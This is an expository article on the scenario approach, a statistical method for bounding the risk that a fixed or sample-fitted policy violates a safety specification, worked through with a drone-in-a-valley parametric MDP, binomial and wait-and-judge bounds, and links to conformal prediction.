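# The scenario approach: verifying an AI policy's safety over sampled environment models

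## Why a policy is checked against many environment models

The scenario approach is a statistical method for bounding the probability that a design fails in conditions its designers have not examined. The designers draw a finite number of cases at random, choose or test the design on those cases, and use a theorem to bound the probability of failure in the next case drawn. The method was developed in control engineering, where the design is usually a controller and each case is a variant of the machine under control. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves mathematical statements about programs and machines, have since applied it to systems that act in uncertain surroundings, where each case is a complete model of the environment.

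A policy is the rule that chooses a system's actions, such as a lookup table or a neural network. An environment model is a mathematical or simulated description of how the surroundings respond to those actions. A specification is a precise safety requirement, such as a crash probability of at most 0.1. A verifier is a program that determines whether a policy meets a specification in a given model. As Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) stress in their survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, any proof it produces applies to the model and not the actual system, so the proof's value depends heavily on which model the engineers chose to check.

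### A drone in a valley

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard example in which a drone has to carry a payload from one end of a valley to the other without hitting anything. The model divides the valley into a three-dimensional grid. At each step the drone moves one cell north, south, east, west, up or down, and the wind may push it one cell downwind, with a probability that depends on the wind speed. Some cells contain obstacles and some make up the target area.

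This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. Here a state records the drone's position, the current weather (sunny or stormy) and the general wind direction. The next state depends only on the present state and action. The simplest kind of policy assigns one action to each state. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, so a verifier can compute the probability that the drone reaches the target or hits an obstacle. A specification compares such a quantity with a threshold. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can do this efficiently if every transition probability is given as a number.

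Nobody can give fixed transition probabilities for the drone, because they depend on the weather, which differs from day to day. A parametric MDP instead writes these probabilities as expressions in unknown parameters that describe how the weather affects the drone in each zone of the valley and how it may change during the flight. Putting in values for the parameters gives an ordinary MDP, so each day is a different MDP on the same grid. The version that Badings and colleagues tested had about 10,000 states and 900 parameters. Historical weather data supply a probability distribution over the parameter values, and each draw from it gives a sampled model, or scenario, that represents one possible day.

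Suppose a single policy must serve every day, as in Schnitzer, Abate and Parker's *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024). Badings and colleagues instead let the operator see the weather first and pick a policy to suit it, which is an easier requirement to meet. The single policy meets the specification on some days and violates it on others. Its risk is the probability that it violates the specification in a newly drawn model.

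A toy model from Badings and colleagues illustrates risk, the probability that a randomly drawn model violates the specification. It has one parameter, v, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and no choices to make. The specification requires that the probability of reaching a certain state be at most 0.13. This holds for v between 0.13 and 0.525 and again between 0.89 and 1, so a random draw satisfies it with probability 0.395 + 0.11 = 0.505, and the risk is 0.495. An engineer who tested only v = 0.5 and v = 1 would find both safe and miss the unsafe values between 0.525 and 0.89. With 900 parameters, the safe region can't be drawn, and Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) note in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* that computing the probability exactly is in general undecidable. The scenario approach therefore uses sampling.

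### Gusts, days and the luck of the draw

Three kinds of chance enter the problem, and most misreadings of the final result come from mixing them up.

Gusts are random within a single day, so the same policy in the same weather may deliver the payload on one flight and crash on the next. The threshold in the specification accounts for this by allowing a crash probability of up to 0.1.

The weather also varies between days, so the policy's crash probability might be 0.02 on a calm day and 0.4 on a rough one. The risk is the probability of drawing a day whose crash probability exceeds the threshold, and ε (epsilon) is an upper bound on this risk.

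Then there is luck in which days the engineers happened to draw. They see only N sampled models, and all N might be calm. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, point out that one could even draw the same case N times over. No method can generalise from a sample like that. The number β (beta) bounds the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the stated ε is wrong, and 1 − β is the confidence. Confidence is cheap: the required N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so engineers can set β to 10⁻¹⁰ and, for practical purposes, forget about it. A small ε costs far more, since N grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. (Notation varies between papers. Badings and colleagues write β for the confidence itself, so their 0.99 is a β of 0.01 in the notation used here.)

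Suppose the engineers fix the drone's policy, draw their days, check the policy on each one, and arrive at ε = 0.05 with β = 0.001. They can then say with at least 99.9% confidence that a newly drawn day has at most a 5% chance of being one on which this policy's crash probability exceeds 10%. If the draws follow the real weather, that means an average of at most about 18 such days a year.

The guarantee allows the drone to crash on more than 5% of its flights. The policy might crash every time on the bad days and up to 10% of the time on the good days, so the overall crash probability could be as high as 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. The guarantee does not identify the bad days or limit how bad they are. It covers only days drawn from the same distribution as the sample, so it no longer applies if the drone moves to a windier valley. The 99.9% confidence describes the procedure: engineers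 who repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples would state a false ε at most about once in a thousand times, and they could not tell from their data which time it was.

The same sample can support several such statements. In an example from Cubuktepe and colleagues, the probability that a policy completes the mission on a given day is above 0.78 with confidence 0.99 and above 0.81 with confidence 0.95. In terms of risk, these are ε = 0.22 with β = 0.01 and ε = 0.19 with β = 0.05. Both are valid, and each ε can be interpreted only together with its β.

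What "newly drawn" means depends on the sampling distribution. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, observe that this distribution can describe how often cases actually occur or only how much weight the designer gives them. The mathematics is the same either way, but the result can be read as "18 days a year" only when the distribution describes real frequencies.

### Why not one model, or all of them

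The most common alternative is to fit a single best-guess model to the data and design for it. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, describe this as the traditional workflow in control. They explain that it disappoints on complex systems because the measure used to fit the model is usually not the one that matters for the controller's performance. A model can be fairly accurate on average and still be wrong about the few things that safety depends on.

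In a worked example from the 2009 tutorial by Campi and colleagues, a controller must cancel noise in a simple system with four coefficients, none of them known precisely. The controller designed for the best-guess values removes the noise completely if those values are exactly right. A second controller, chosen to do as well as possible in the worst of 5,206 sampled systems, is guaranteed to keep the variance of the output (how much noise remains) at or below 1.16 in all but 1% of systems. It does worse than the first controller on the best-guess system, though still quite well. On other plausible systems, the first controller's variance exceeds 1.16. The same trade-off applies to the drone. A planner who models only a typical day will choose a short route close to the obstacles, which is safe and quick in light wind, but the longer detour is better when the wind picks up.

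At the other extreme, one can require the policy to be safe for every possible parameter value. A policy that meets this requirement has a stronger guarantee than any sampling method can give, since no bad cases remain. The drone's policy will probably not meet it, because the valley gets a rare storm in which no policy can fly safely. Every policy then fails the test, so the test cannot distinguish a policy that fails only in that storm from one that fails every other day. Checking the requirement also means solving an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each parameter value. Cubuktepe and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

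An extreme example by Calafiore and Campi shows how much a tiny set of bad cases can matter. The task is to find the smallest number x that meets a requirement depending on a random quantity. In one case in a million, x must be at least 1,000,000; in all others, it need only be at least 0. Meeting the requirement in every case gives x = 1,000,000, while tolerating a risk just above one in a million gives x = 0. They offer this partly as an advertisement for tolerating some risk and partly as a warning. Accepting a small risk ε can improve the result enormously, but it leaves the rare case entirely unprotected. Whether that is sensible depends on what happens in the rare case, and ε measures only how probable that case is.

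A third option still assumes the worst case but simplifies the model. An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a range, and the verifier assumes the worst value in each range. This is tractable because the usual algorithms treat the uncertainty at each state as independent of the uncertainty at every other state. Weather violates this assumption because the same wind blows through the whole valley. Suppose the drone has to pass two gaps, and an east wind gives it a crash probability of 0.08 at the first gap and none at the second, while a west wind does the reverse. On any actual day the crash probability is 0.08, which is within the threshold of 0.1. An interval model allows the east wind at the first gap and the west wind at the second on the same flight, which gives a crash probability of 1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15, so the policy fails even though the two winds never occur on the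 same day. Badings and colleagues give a similar example from computer networks, where a channel's packet loss rate does not depend on whether the sender is probing the line or transmitting data.

Drawing whole days avoids this because each sampled model has a single consistent set of weather conditions, which preserves every dependence between states. It also accounts for how common or rare different weather is, which the worst-case methods do not. The engineers do not need to know the distribution or assume a shape for it, but they do need to be able to draw from it, and the standard theory requires the draws to be independent.

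### From robust control to MDPs

The method began as a way round two optimisation problems that computers cannot, in general, solve efficiently. One, studied since the work of Charnes and Cooper in 1959, is to find a design that satisfies its constraints with high probability. The other, robust optimisation, is to find a design that satisfies all of them. Calafiore and Campi proposed drawing N constraints at random and solving the ordinary problem that has only those. They proved that for any convex problem (roughly, one with no false optima in which a search can get stuck), the solution violates few of the unseen constraints, whatever distribution the constraints are drawn from. A year later, in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006), they applied the idea to a large family of NP-hard control problems, which become solvable in polynomial time if the engineer accepts a small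 risk of violation.

The early bounds required more samples than necessary. For a design with ten adjustable numbers, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the 2005 formula requires about 100 million samples and the 2006 formula requires 8,675. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) reduced the number to 2,942. Their bound cannot be improved without restricting the class of problems, because for some convex problems the formula gives the probability of an excessive violation exactly. Later work removed the requirement of convexity.

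In 2020, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the method to MDPs. Each sampled constraint became a sampled environment model that a model checker could verify, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the model's number of states or parameters. Badings and colleagues, a team that included the original authors, later simplified the method and corrected a technical error in the bound for samples that contain violations, which made that bound slightly more conservative. Schnitzer and colleagues then dropped the assumption that engineers know each sampled model exactly, and estimated the models from observed runs instead.

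*Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (Oura and Ito, 2025) uses scenario optimisation to study causes in parametric MDPs, where a cause is an event that makes a later event more probable. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and is the general name for guarantees that come with both an ε and a β. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) extends a related sampling method to MDPs and combines it with simulation, so it also works on models whose internal structure is unavailable.

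## The bound for a policy fixed before the models are drawn

The simplest bound needs no optimisation theory. It applies when the engineers settle on the drone's policy and specification before they look at any weather data. Checking the sampled days is then ordinary validation on held-out data. As Campi and colleagues point out, such validation uses data for testing that could have gone into the design.

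### When every model passes

Call the policy's unknown risk R. A sampled day passes with probability 1 − R and the draws are independent, so all N days pass with probability (1 − R)ᴺ. If R is larger than ε, that probability is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineers choose N so that (1 − ε)ᴺ is at most β, and they state that the risk is at most ε only if every day passes. A policy with a risk above ε then has less than a β chance of earning the statement. Solving for N gives

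N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For the drone example with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, N is 135. When ε is small, N is close to ln(1/β)/ε. The table gives the number of models the engineers must draw, and the policy must pass on all of them.

| Bound on the risk, ε | β = 0.05 | β = 10⁻³ | β = 10⁻⁶ | β = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 | 132 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 1,375 | 2,750 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 | 27,618 |
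| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 | 138,149 | 276,297 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 | 13,815,504 | 27,631,008 |

Going from β = 10⁻⁶ to β = 10⁻¹² only doubles N, while dividing ε by ten multiplies N by ten.

A small β means that a bad policy is unlikely to pass, but a policy that has passed may still be likely to be bad. If a team submitted only bad policies, it would earn very few certificates, and all of them would be false.

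The formula does not depend on the number of states or parameters because the verifier reduces each model to a pass or a fail, and the probability of a pass is a single number however many parameters the model has. Model size affects only the time each check takes, and a larger model can be faster to check. In the benchmarks of Badings and colleagues, 1,000 samples of an anonymity protocol with 8.4 million states took 0.17 seconds, while 1,000 samples of an electronic circuit with 0.87 million states took 157 seconds.

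Bounding the probability of rare failures takes many samples, and the computing time grows with them. Badings and colleagues needed 9.5 minutes on a 32-core computer to sample and check 5,000 days for the drone. At that rate, 1,375 days take under three minutes, 13,809 take 26 minutes and 13.8 million take 18 days. If each check took a minute, 13.8 million of them would take 26 years. Weather records are far too short to supply that many samples, since 13.8 million days is about 37,800 years. Engineers who want a one-in-a-million bound therefore have to draw days from a statistical weather generator, and the bound then applies to the generator's weather.

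A sample with no failures also cannot show whether the risk is small or zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in estimating how often a language model produces harmful text. When a sample contained no harmful outputs, the lower end of the standard interval was zero, and raising it above zero takes an extremely large sample if the true probability is small.

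### When some models fail

Usually a few models fail. The number of failures, k, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. The engineers can then ask how large the risk could be before so few failures became implausible. The upper bound is the value of ε at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly β:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β

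Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i models out of N. When k = 0, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, which gives the zero-failure bound again. If all N models fail, ε is 1. The formula gives the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which standard statistics packages can compute.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the bound for a lower limit on a success rate, and the proof for an upper limit on a risk is the mirror image. The bound rises with k, so it falls below the true risk only when k is at or below some cut-off. By the definition of the bound, a count that low has probability less than β under the true risk. The engineers therefore state a false bound with probability less than β, for every N and every R, with no large-sample approximation.

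The actual error rate is usually somewhat lower than β because k can only be a whole number. For example, with N = 100, β = 0.1 and a true risk of 0.26, the bound is false only if 19 or fewer models fail, which happens 6.6% of the time. If 20 fail, the bound is 0.261, just above the true risk.

Approximate formulas give narrower intervals, but those intervals can cover the true value less often than the stated confidence level. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which bounds how often an agent's sensors misread its surroundings, rejects the popular Wilson interval because it can have this problem in finite samples, especially when the probability is close to 0 or 1. A safe policy's risk is close to 0, so the exact bound is the sensible choice here too.

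The same arithmetic works when each trial is a single run. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify reinforcement-learning policies whose internals are unavailable. It resets the simulator before each episode and draws a new starting state and new noise, so the episodes are independent. The result bounds the probability that an episode fails, which is different from the risk. If the drone's engineers flew once on each newly drawn day, they would bound the overall crash probability over both gusts and weather, but they would not learn whether the crashes were concentrated on a few terrible days.

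The engineers must fix N in advance, a condition that is easy to break by accident. Suppose they plan for 1,375 models, with ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, and the policy fails on one of them. A plan that allowed one failure from the outset would have required 1,661 models. If they now draw the other 286 and the policy passes on all of them, a bad policy has had two chances to be certified, and they can guarantee only that the probability of certifying it is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. That increase is tolerable for one extension, but engineers who keep extending the sample until the policy is certified have no guarantee.

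Badings and colleagues derive a weaker bound in a different way. Their Theorem 2 uses the same equation with β/N in place of β. For 20 failures in 100 models and 90% confidence, they obtain a probability of at least 0.654 that a new model satisfies the specification, while the exact binomial bound gives 0.739. The corresponding upper bounds on risk are 34.6% and 26.1%. The table shows the same comparison for other counts. Its exact binomial figures agree with those that *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists for deciding when a simple model can replace a complex one.

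| Failures in 100 models | Exact binomial bound on risk | Theorem 2 bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| 20 | 26.1% | 34.6% |

The factor 1/N comes from treating the failing models as constraints that an optimiser has discarded. The proof applies a theorem by Campi and Garatti that requires the number of discarded constraints to be known in advance, but nobody knows k, the number of failing models, until the verifier has finished. The proof therefore establishes N separate statements, one for each k from 0 to N − 1, and allows each a probability β/N of being false. By the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities), all N statements hold together with confidence 1 − β, including the one for the k that the verifier finds.

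With a fixed policy and a fixed threshold, this precaution is unnecessary. The binomial argument already covers every possible k, because the bound fails exactly when k is at or below a single cut-off. The precaution matters for an intermediate result in their proof, which uses a stricter threshold, the worst score among the models that passed. That threshold depends on the sample, and without the precaution the bound on it can fail more often than β, for example 17% of the time with two models and β = 0.1.

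The factor's effect depends on the sample. For a clean sample with ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, Theorem 2 requires 2,138 models instead of 1,375. With thousands of models, the difference in the bound is small. For the drone in evenly distributed weather, Badings and colleagues report with 90% confidence that at least 91.1% of days are satisfactory. Their published bounds imply that about 362 of the 5,000 sampled days failed, and the exact binomial bound for that count is about 92.3%.

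### Letting the sample set the threshold

If the engineers don't know what crash probability to demand, they can compute the policy's crash probability in each of the N sampled models and use the highest as the threshold. By Theorem 1 of Badings and colleagues, with confidence 1 − β, the policy's crash probability in a newly drawn model exceeds that threshold with probability at most 1 − β^(1/N). This bound equals the ε that the engineers would get if all N models passed a threshold fixed beforehand.

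The guarantee holds even though every sampled model passes by construction. Suppose a new model's crash probability exceeds some level p with probability exactly ε. If at least one sampled model reaches p, the worst sampled crash probability is at least p, so a new model exceeds it with probability at most ε. The guarantee fails only if all N sampled models fall below p, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ.

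In the one-parameter toy model, Badings and colleagues drew ten values and used the worst probability of reaching the unwanted state, 0.142, as the threshold. A new draw stays at or below this threshold with probability at least 0.794 at 90% confidence, or 0.631 at 99%. With 100 draws, these lower bounds rise to 0.977 and 0.955, but the threshold also tends to rise, so the guarantee is usually for a worse level of performance. When the team repeated the procedure 10,000 times on a data-transmission protocol, samples of 10,000 models gave thresholds that were higher on average, and less variable, than samples of 1,000.

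Control engineers have long used this approach. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes software that estimates the worst case by reporting the worst performance among the sampled systems. The software chooses N using the zero-failure formula above, which control engineers call the "log-over-log" bound. Systems that perform worse may well exist, and the method shows only that they are rare. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) derives sample sizes for this and harder control problems from the binomial distribution.

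A single freak storm in the sample can make the worst score useless as a threshold. The engineers can instead set aside the k worst models and use the next one's score, provided they choose k before seeing the results. The risk can be found by replacing each model's score with the probability that a new model would score worse. If the scores have no ties, these N probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. Worse scores have smaller probabilities, so the threshold has the (k + 1)th smallest. That probability exceeds ε exactly when at most k of the N probabilities are ε or less, which happens with the probability given by the binomial sum in the Clopper–Pearson equation.

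The engineers can fix the threshold and count the failures, or fix the number of failures and find the matching threshold. The same equation applies in both cases. Statisticians call the sorted values of a sample its order statistics. When the threshold is the (k + 1)th worst score, the risk follows a Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution, with an average of (k + 1)/(N + 1).

Conformal prediction, a popular way of attaching error margins to a machine-learning model's outputs, relies on the same fact. Its users measure the model's errors on fresh calibration data, sort them, and take one near the top as the margin. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) showed in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* that this amounts to solving a scenario problem with one variable. The problem is to find the smallest number that is at least as large as every error left after discarding the k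 largest. They recovered the known conformal guarantees from the scenario theorems.

The usual conformal guarantee bounds the risk averaged over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. If they draw 100 models and then one more, each of the 101 is equally likely to have the worst score, so the new one does worse than all the others with probability 1/101, or just under 1%. For about 37% of samples, the risk is above that average. To be 90% confident about the sample they actually have, the engineers must allow for a risk of 2.3%, and for β = 10⁻⁶ they must allow for 12.9%. Engineers who calibrate once and then operate the drone for years need a bound that holds for their own sample with high confidence, which the conformal literature calls calibration-conditional.

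Even specialists have failed to meet the requirement to choose k in advance. O'Sullivan and colleagues object that Lin and Bansal, in a 2024 method for verifying neural networks, chose the number of samples to discard only after seeing the samples, which the theorem they relied on does not allow.

The engineers may also want thresholds for several quantities, such as the drone's crash probability and its flight time. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, shows that they can add the separate bounds. Suppose the two thresholds have risk bounds ε₁ and ε₂, which are false with probability at most β₁ and β₂ respectively. Then, with confidence at least 1 − β₁ − β₂, a new model exceeds at least one threshold with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. This holds whether or not the two quantities are independent.

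*Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) explains why the same distribution appears in both fields. A new model exceeds the threshold exactly when adding it to the sample would make it one of the models that determine the threshold. There are k + 1 of these, the k that the engineers set aside and the one that supplies the threshold's value. Because this number is the same in every sample, the Beta distribution is exact. When the number varies between samples, as it can when the sampled models also shape the policy, the Beta distribution is generally wrong conditional on the number observed.

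### How bad the violations are

All violations count equally toward the risk, however large they are. With a threshold of 0.1, a day with a crash probability of 0.11 counts as much as a day with a crash probability of 0.9.

*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) extends the worst-of-N argument to measures of severity from finance. The Value-at-Risk at level ε is the lowest loss that outcomes exceed with probability at most ε. The worst of N samples is at least this large with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which restates the result above. Value-at-Risk marks where the worst losses begin but doesn't measure how large they get. The Conditional Value-at-Risk at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, so it does depend on the size of those losses.

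To bound the average loss, Akella and colleagues also need to know the largest possible loss. Suppose the policy's worst crash probability over 1,375 sampled days is 0.08. Then, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the crash probability exceeds 0.08 on at most 1% of days. A crash probability cannot exceed 1, so even if the drone always crashed on those days, its average crash probability over all days would be at most 0.99 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0892.

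They apply the same reasoning to the tail. For this kind of loss, and for ε smaller than α, their bound on the Conditional Value-at-Risk simplifies to the worst sampled loss plus ε/α times the gap between it and the largest possible loss. For the worst 10% of days, the average crash probability is at most 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.172. For the worst 2% the bound is 0.54, and for the worst 1% it is 1, which gives no information. The sample therefore limits severity only in a tail noticeably thicker than ε, and learning about thinner tails takes as many samples as certifying rarer failures.

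The need for a known maximum is not a problem for crash probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. For damage or money, engineers have to assume a maximum, and the bound grows in proportion to it. Any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution needs such a maximum, because a loss too rare to appear in the sample can raise the average by any amount if it is large enough, as in Calafiore and Campi's one-in-a-million example.

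Akella and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated team of three wheeled robots that had to reach their goals within 30 seconds while staying at least 0.15 metres apart. Each sample was one run from random starting positions to random goals, with a negative score if the robots failed. With ε = 0.02 and 95% confidence, the formula required 149 runs. They computed a bound on the average loss in the worst 10% of runs, repeated the procedure 50 times, and compared the results with an estimate from 20,000 runs. All 50 bounds held, although two or three failures would have been consistent with 95% confidence. The score could not fall below −0.1. This floor supplied the known maximum loss, but it also meant that all collisions bad enough to reach it counted as equally severe.

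## The bound when the same models were used to choose the policy

The binomial count works because the engineers choose the policy before they draw the models. If they also use the sampled days to choose the policy, a full set of passes may be very weak evidence that it is safe. In an extreme case, the policy could store the weather of all 135 sampled days, fly a safe route on those days, and fly into the valley wall on any other. It would pass every check even though its risk of crashing on a new day is close to 1.

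Ordinary selection has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 candidate routes, each with a risk just above 5%, and the routes fail independently. Each route has about a 0.1% chance of passing on all 135 days. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes on every day is about 63%, and if one does, the engineers will pick it.

The scenario approach contributes a bound for a policy checked on the same models used to choose it, with no data held back. The bound depends on how many of the sampled models were needed to determine the policy.

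### The scenario program

The engineers look for the cheapest policy that passes in every sampled model:

minimise c(x) subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Here x is the list of adjustable numbers that define the policy, c(x) is a cost such as flight time, δᵢ is the i-th sampled model, and f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 means that the policy passes in that model. Suppose that x contains d numbers and that the cost and every constraint are convex in x. The 2008 theorem of Campi and Garatti then bounds the probability of drawing a sample that leads to a policy with a risk above ε. That probability is at most

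Σ (i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

The engineers set this sum equal to β and solve for ε. The constraints may depend on the sampled model in any way, because the theorem requires convexity only in x.

This is the Clopper–Pearson sum with d − 1 in place of the number of failures. A policy whose d parameters were fitted to the sample and that passes in every model therefore has the same bound as a policy fixed in advance that fails in d − 1 models.

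The 2021 survey by Campi and colleagues gives a medical example. A doctor wants to predict the severity of a disease from a cheap test, and has results for 100 patients who took both the cheap test and an invasive, accurate one. The prediction is a band of constant width around a straight line, and the program finds the narrowest band that contains all 100 patients. It has three variables (the line's slope, its intercept and the band's width), so d = 3. With β = 10⁻³, the bound is ε = 0.108, so at most 10.8% of new patients fall outside the band. If the doctor had fixed the band beforehand and all 100 patients had fallen inside it, the bound would have been 6.7%.

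The straight line fit these data poorly, so the band contained a lot of empty space. A quadratic curve gave a much thinner band, but it has one more variable, so d = 4 and ε rises to 0.125. Both bounds are valid because a wrong guess about the disease, such as the straight line, only makes the band wider, which the doctor can see.

The theorem is exact in this example. Campi and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 100 patients from each of two quite different populations, and the risk of the straight band had the same distribution in both, with an average of 3/101.

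### Why few supporting models mean low risk

Only three of the 100 patients touch the edges of the straight band. If the doctor deleted the other 97 and solved the program again, the band would be the same. The complexity of a solution is the smallest number of sampled models that would produce it on their own, so here it is 3. In a convex program, the complexity can never exceed d.

Adding a 101st patient shows how this relates to risk. A new patient who falls inside the band leaves it unchanged, and one who falls outside becomes one of the three who determine it. Each of the 101 is equally likely to be the last, as with the worst of 101 scores in conformal prediction, so the probability that the new patient falls outside is 3/101 for any population.

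The same argument works for any number of new patients. Ten new patients all fall inside the band exactly when the three supporting patients among all 110 belong to the original 100, which has probability C(100, 3)/C(110, 3), or about 75%. Calafiore uses this counting argument in his 2026 proof. Together, the probabilities for one, two, three and more new patients determine the whole distribution of the risk as well as its average, and this distribution is the one in the theorem.

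The supporting models must reproduce the solution when the engineers run the same procedure on them alone. In an example from Calafiore, the rule takes N random points on a circle, finds the largest gap between neighbours, and predicts that no new point will land there. The two points at the ends of the gap describe it, but given only those two, the rule would choose the long arc on the other side of the circle. To reproduce the gap, the rule also needs enough of the remaining points to keep every other gap shorter. With 1,000 points and a gap of average size, that takes at least 134 points in total. The average risk for 1,000 points is about 0.75%, whereas a complexity of 2 would suggest 0.2%.

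The circle is a non-convex problem, and in such problems the complexity can exceed the number of variables. The survey by Campi and colleagues has a figure showing a program with two variables and six sampled constraints in which removing any one of the six changes the solution. The complexity can also exceed the number of variables for the drone, because the probability of crashing is not in general a convex function of the numbers that define a policy.

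### Reading the risk off the complexity

Even in convex problems, d can be far larger than the complexity. For example, a controller may have 400 adjustable numbers but depend on only 20 of the sampled models. Engineers can then use a "wait-and-judge" bound, which Campi and Garatti introduced in 2018. They solve the program first, count the supporting models, and use that count to bound the risk.

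Write k for the complexity and b(i) for the binomial probability C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ. The upper bound is the positive ε that solves

N ε b(k) = β [b(k + 1) + b(k + 2) + … + b(N)]

This bound is a rearrangement of the one-sided version in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026). It is only slightly worse than the bound for a complexity known in advance. It requires that the supporting models, those whose individual removal would change the policy, are together enough to reproduce the policy. This condition is mild in convex problems but restrictive in others.

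Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, dropped both convexity and this condition. Their bound is

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N C(N, k)))^(1/(N − k))

for k below N, and 1 when k = N. The procedure need not even be an optimisation. It only has to return a policy that passes in every sampled model, and the engineers have to find k models that reproduce that policy. The table compares the three bounds for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶.

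| Complexity k | Convex, k known in advance | Wait-and-judge | Non-convex formula of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| 11 | 3.4% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 8.9% | 9.8% | 20.4% |
| 100 | 15.1% | 16.1% | 31.7% |

A 2021 theorem by Garatti and Campi, which the survey reports, improves on the last column for non-convex optimisation. Its values are within about 0.2 percentage points of the wait-and-judge column. The theorem also applies to other procedures, provided that adding a model in which the policy already passes leaves the policy unchanged, and adding one in which it fails changes it. An exact optimiser meets these conditions automatically, but most training procedures for neural networks do not, and the 2018 formula can still be useful for them.

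Any supporting set that reproduces the policy gives a valid bound, even if it isn't the smallest, but a larger set gives a weaker bound. Campi and colleagues suggest a greedy search that removes the sampled models one at a time, solves the problem again after each removal, and leaves a model out if the solution stays the same. This means solving the problem N more times, which is easy for a small convex program but can take a lot of computation for anything else.

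The confidence in these bounds covers all the samples the engineers might have drawn, not only those with the complexity they observed. The difference can matter a lot, as in an example from Calafiore where the smallest rectangle with one corner at the origin is drawn around 20 random points in a unit square. If the two coordinates are independent, the complexity is 1 when a single point is both the furthest right and the highest, and 2 otherwise. Treating the observed complexity as fixed would give an expected average risk of 4.8% in the first case and 9.5% in the second, but the true average is 9.3% in both.

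In general, the risk given an observed complexity of k depends on how the probability of seeing that complexity changes as the sample grows. If p(n, k) is the probability that a sample of size n has complexity k, the average risk given k is

1 − [p(N + 1, k) / p(N, k)] × (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1)

When the two probabilities are equal, this reduces to the familiar k/(N + 1). Calafiore also proves that this extra information has no useful substitute. For any sample size, any k of at least 1 and any level of risk below 1, he constructs a procedure whose risk exceeds that level every time its complexity is k. The procedure performs perfectly on almost all samples and terribly on a very rare kind, the only kind with complexity k. The wait-and-judge bound still holds because the probability of drawing such a sample is at most β.

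The other theoretical advance of 2026 is a bound for policies with several requirements, such as a limit on crashes and a limit on flight time, where each requirement has its own set of sampled models. Garatti and colleagues bound all the risks together. The more obvious method is to count the supporting models for each requirement, bound each risk separately, and divide β among the requirements, which allows for every risk being close to its upper limit at once. The joint bound excludes most of those combinations, so it also gives a tighter limit on the probability of violating at least one requirement. Garatti and colleagues still assume that the supporting models reproduce the solution, which limits the bound's use for non-convex problems.

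### Discarding bad models and what it costs

The engineers can also discard freak storms when the sample shapes the policy, so that the drone doesn't have to take a slow and costly route on every other day. Suppose that they decide in advance to discard k models (k again counts discarded models here) and that the final policy fails in all of them. For a convex program with d variables, the bound is the ε that solves

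C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ (i = 0 to k + d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β

In the sum, each discarded model counts as one more variable. The factor in front accounts for the engineers' freedom to choose which models to discard after seeing all of them. With one variable, the factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one for a threshold set by the (k + 1)th worst score.

For N = 1,000, d = 3 and β = 10⁻⁶, ε is 1.9% if the engineers discard no models and 6.2% if they discard 21. The bound holds however they choose which models to discard, even if they use a crude search for the ones that most limit the policy's performance.

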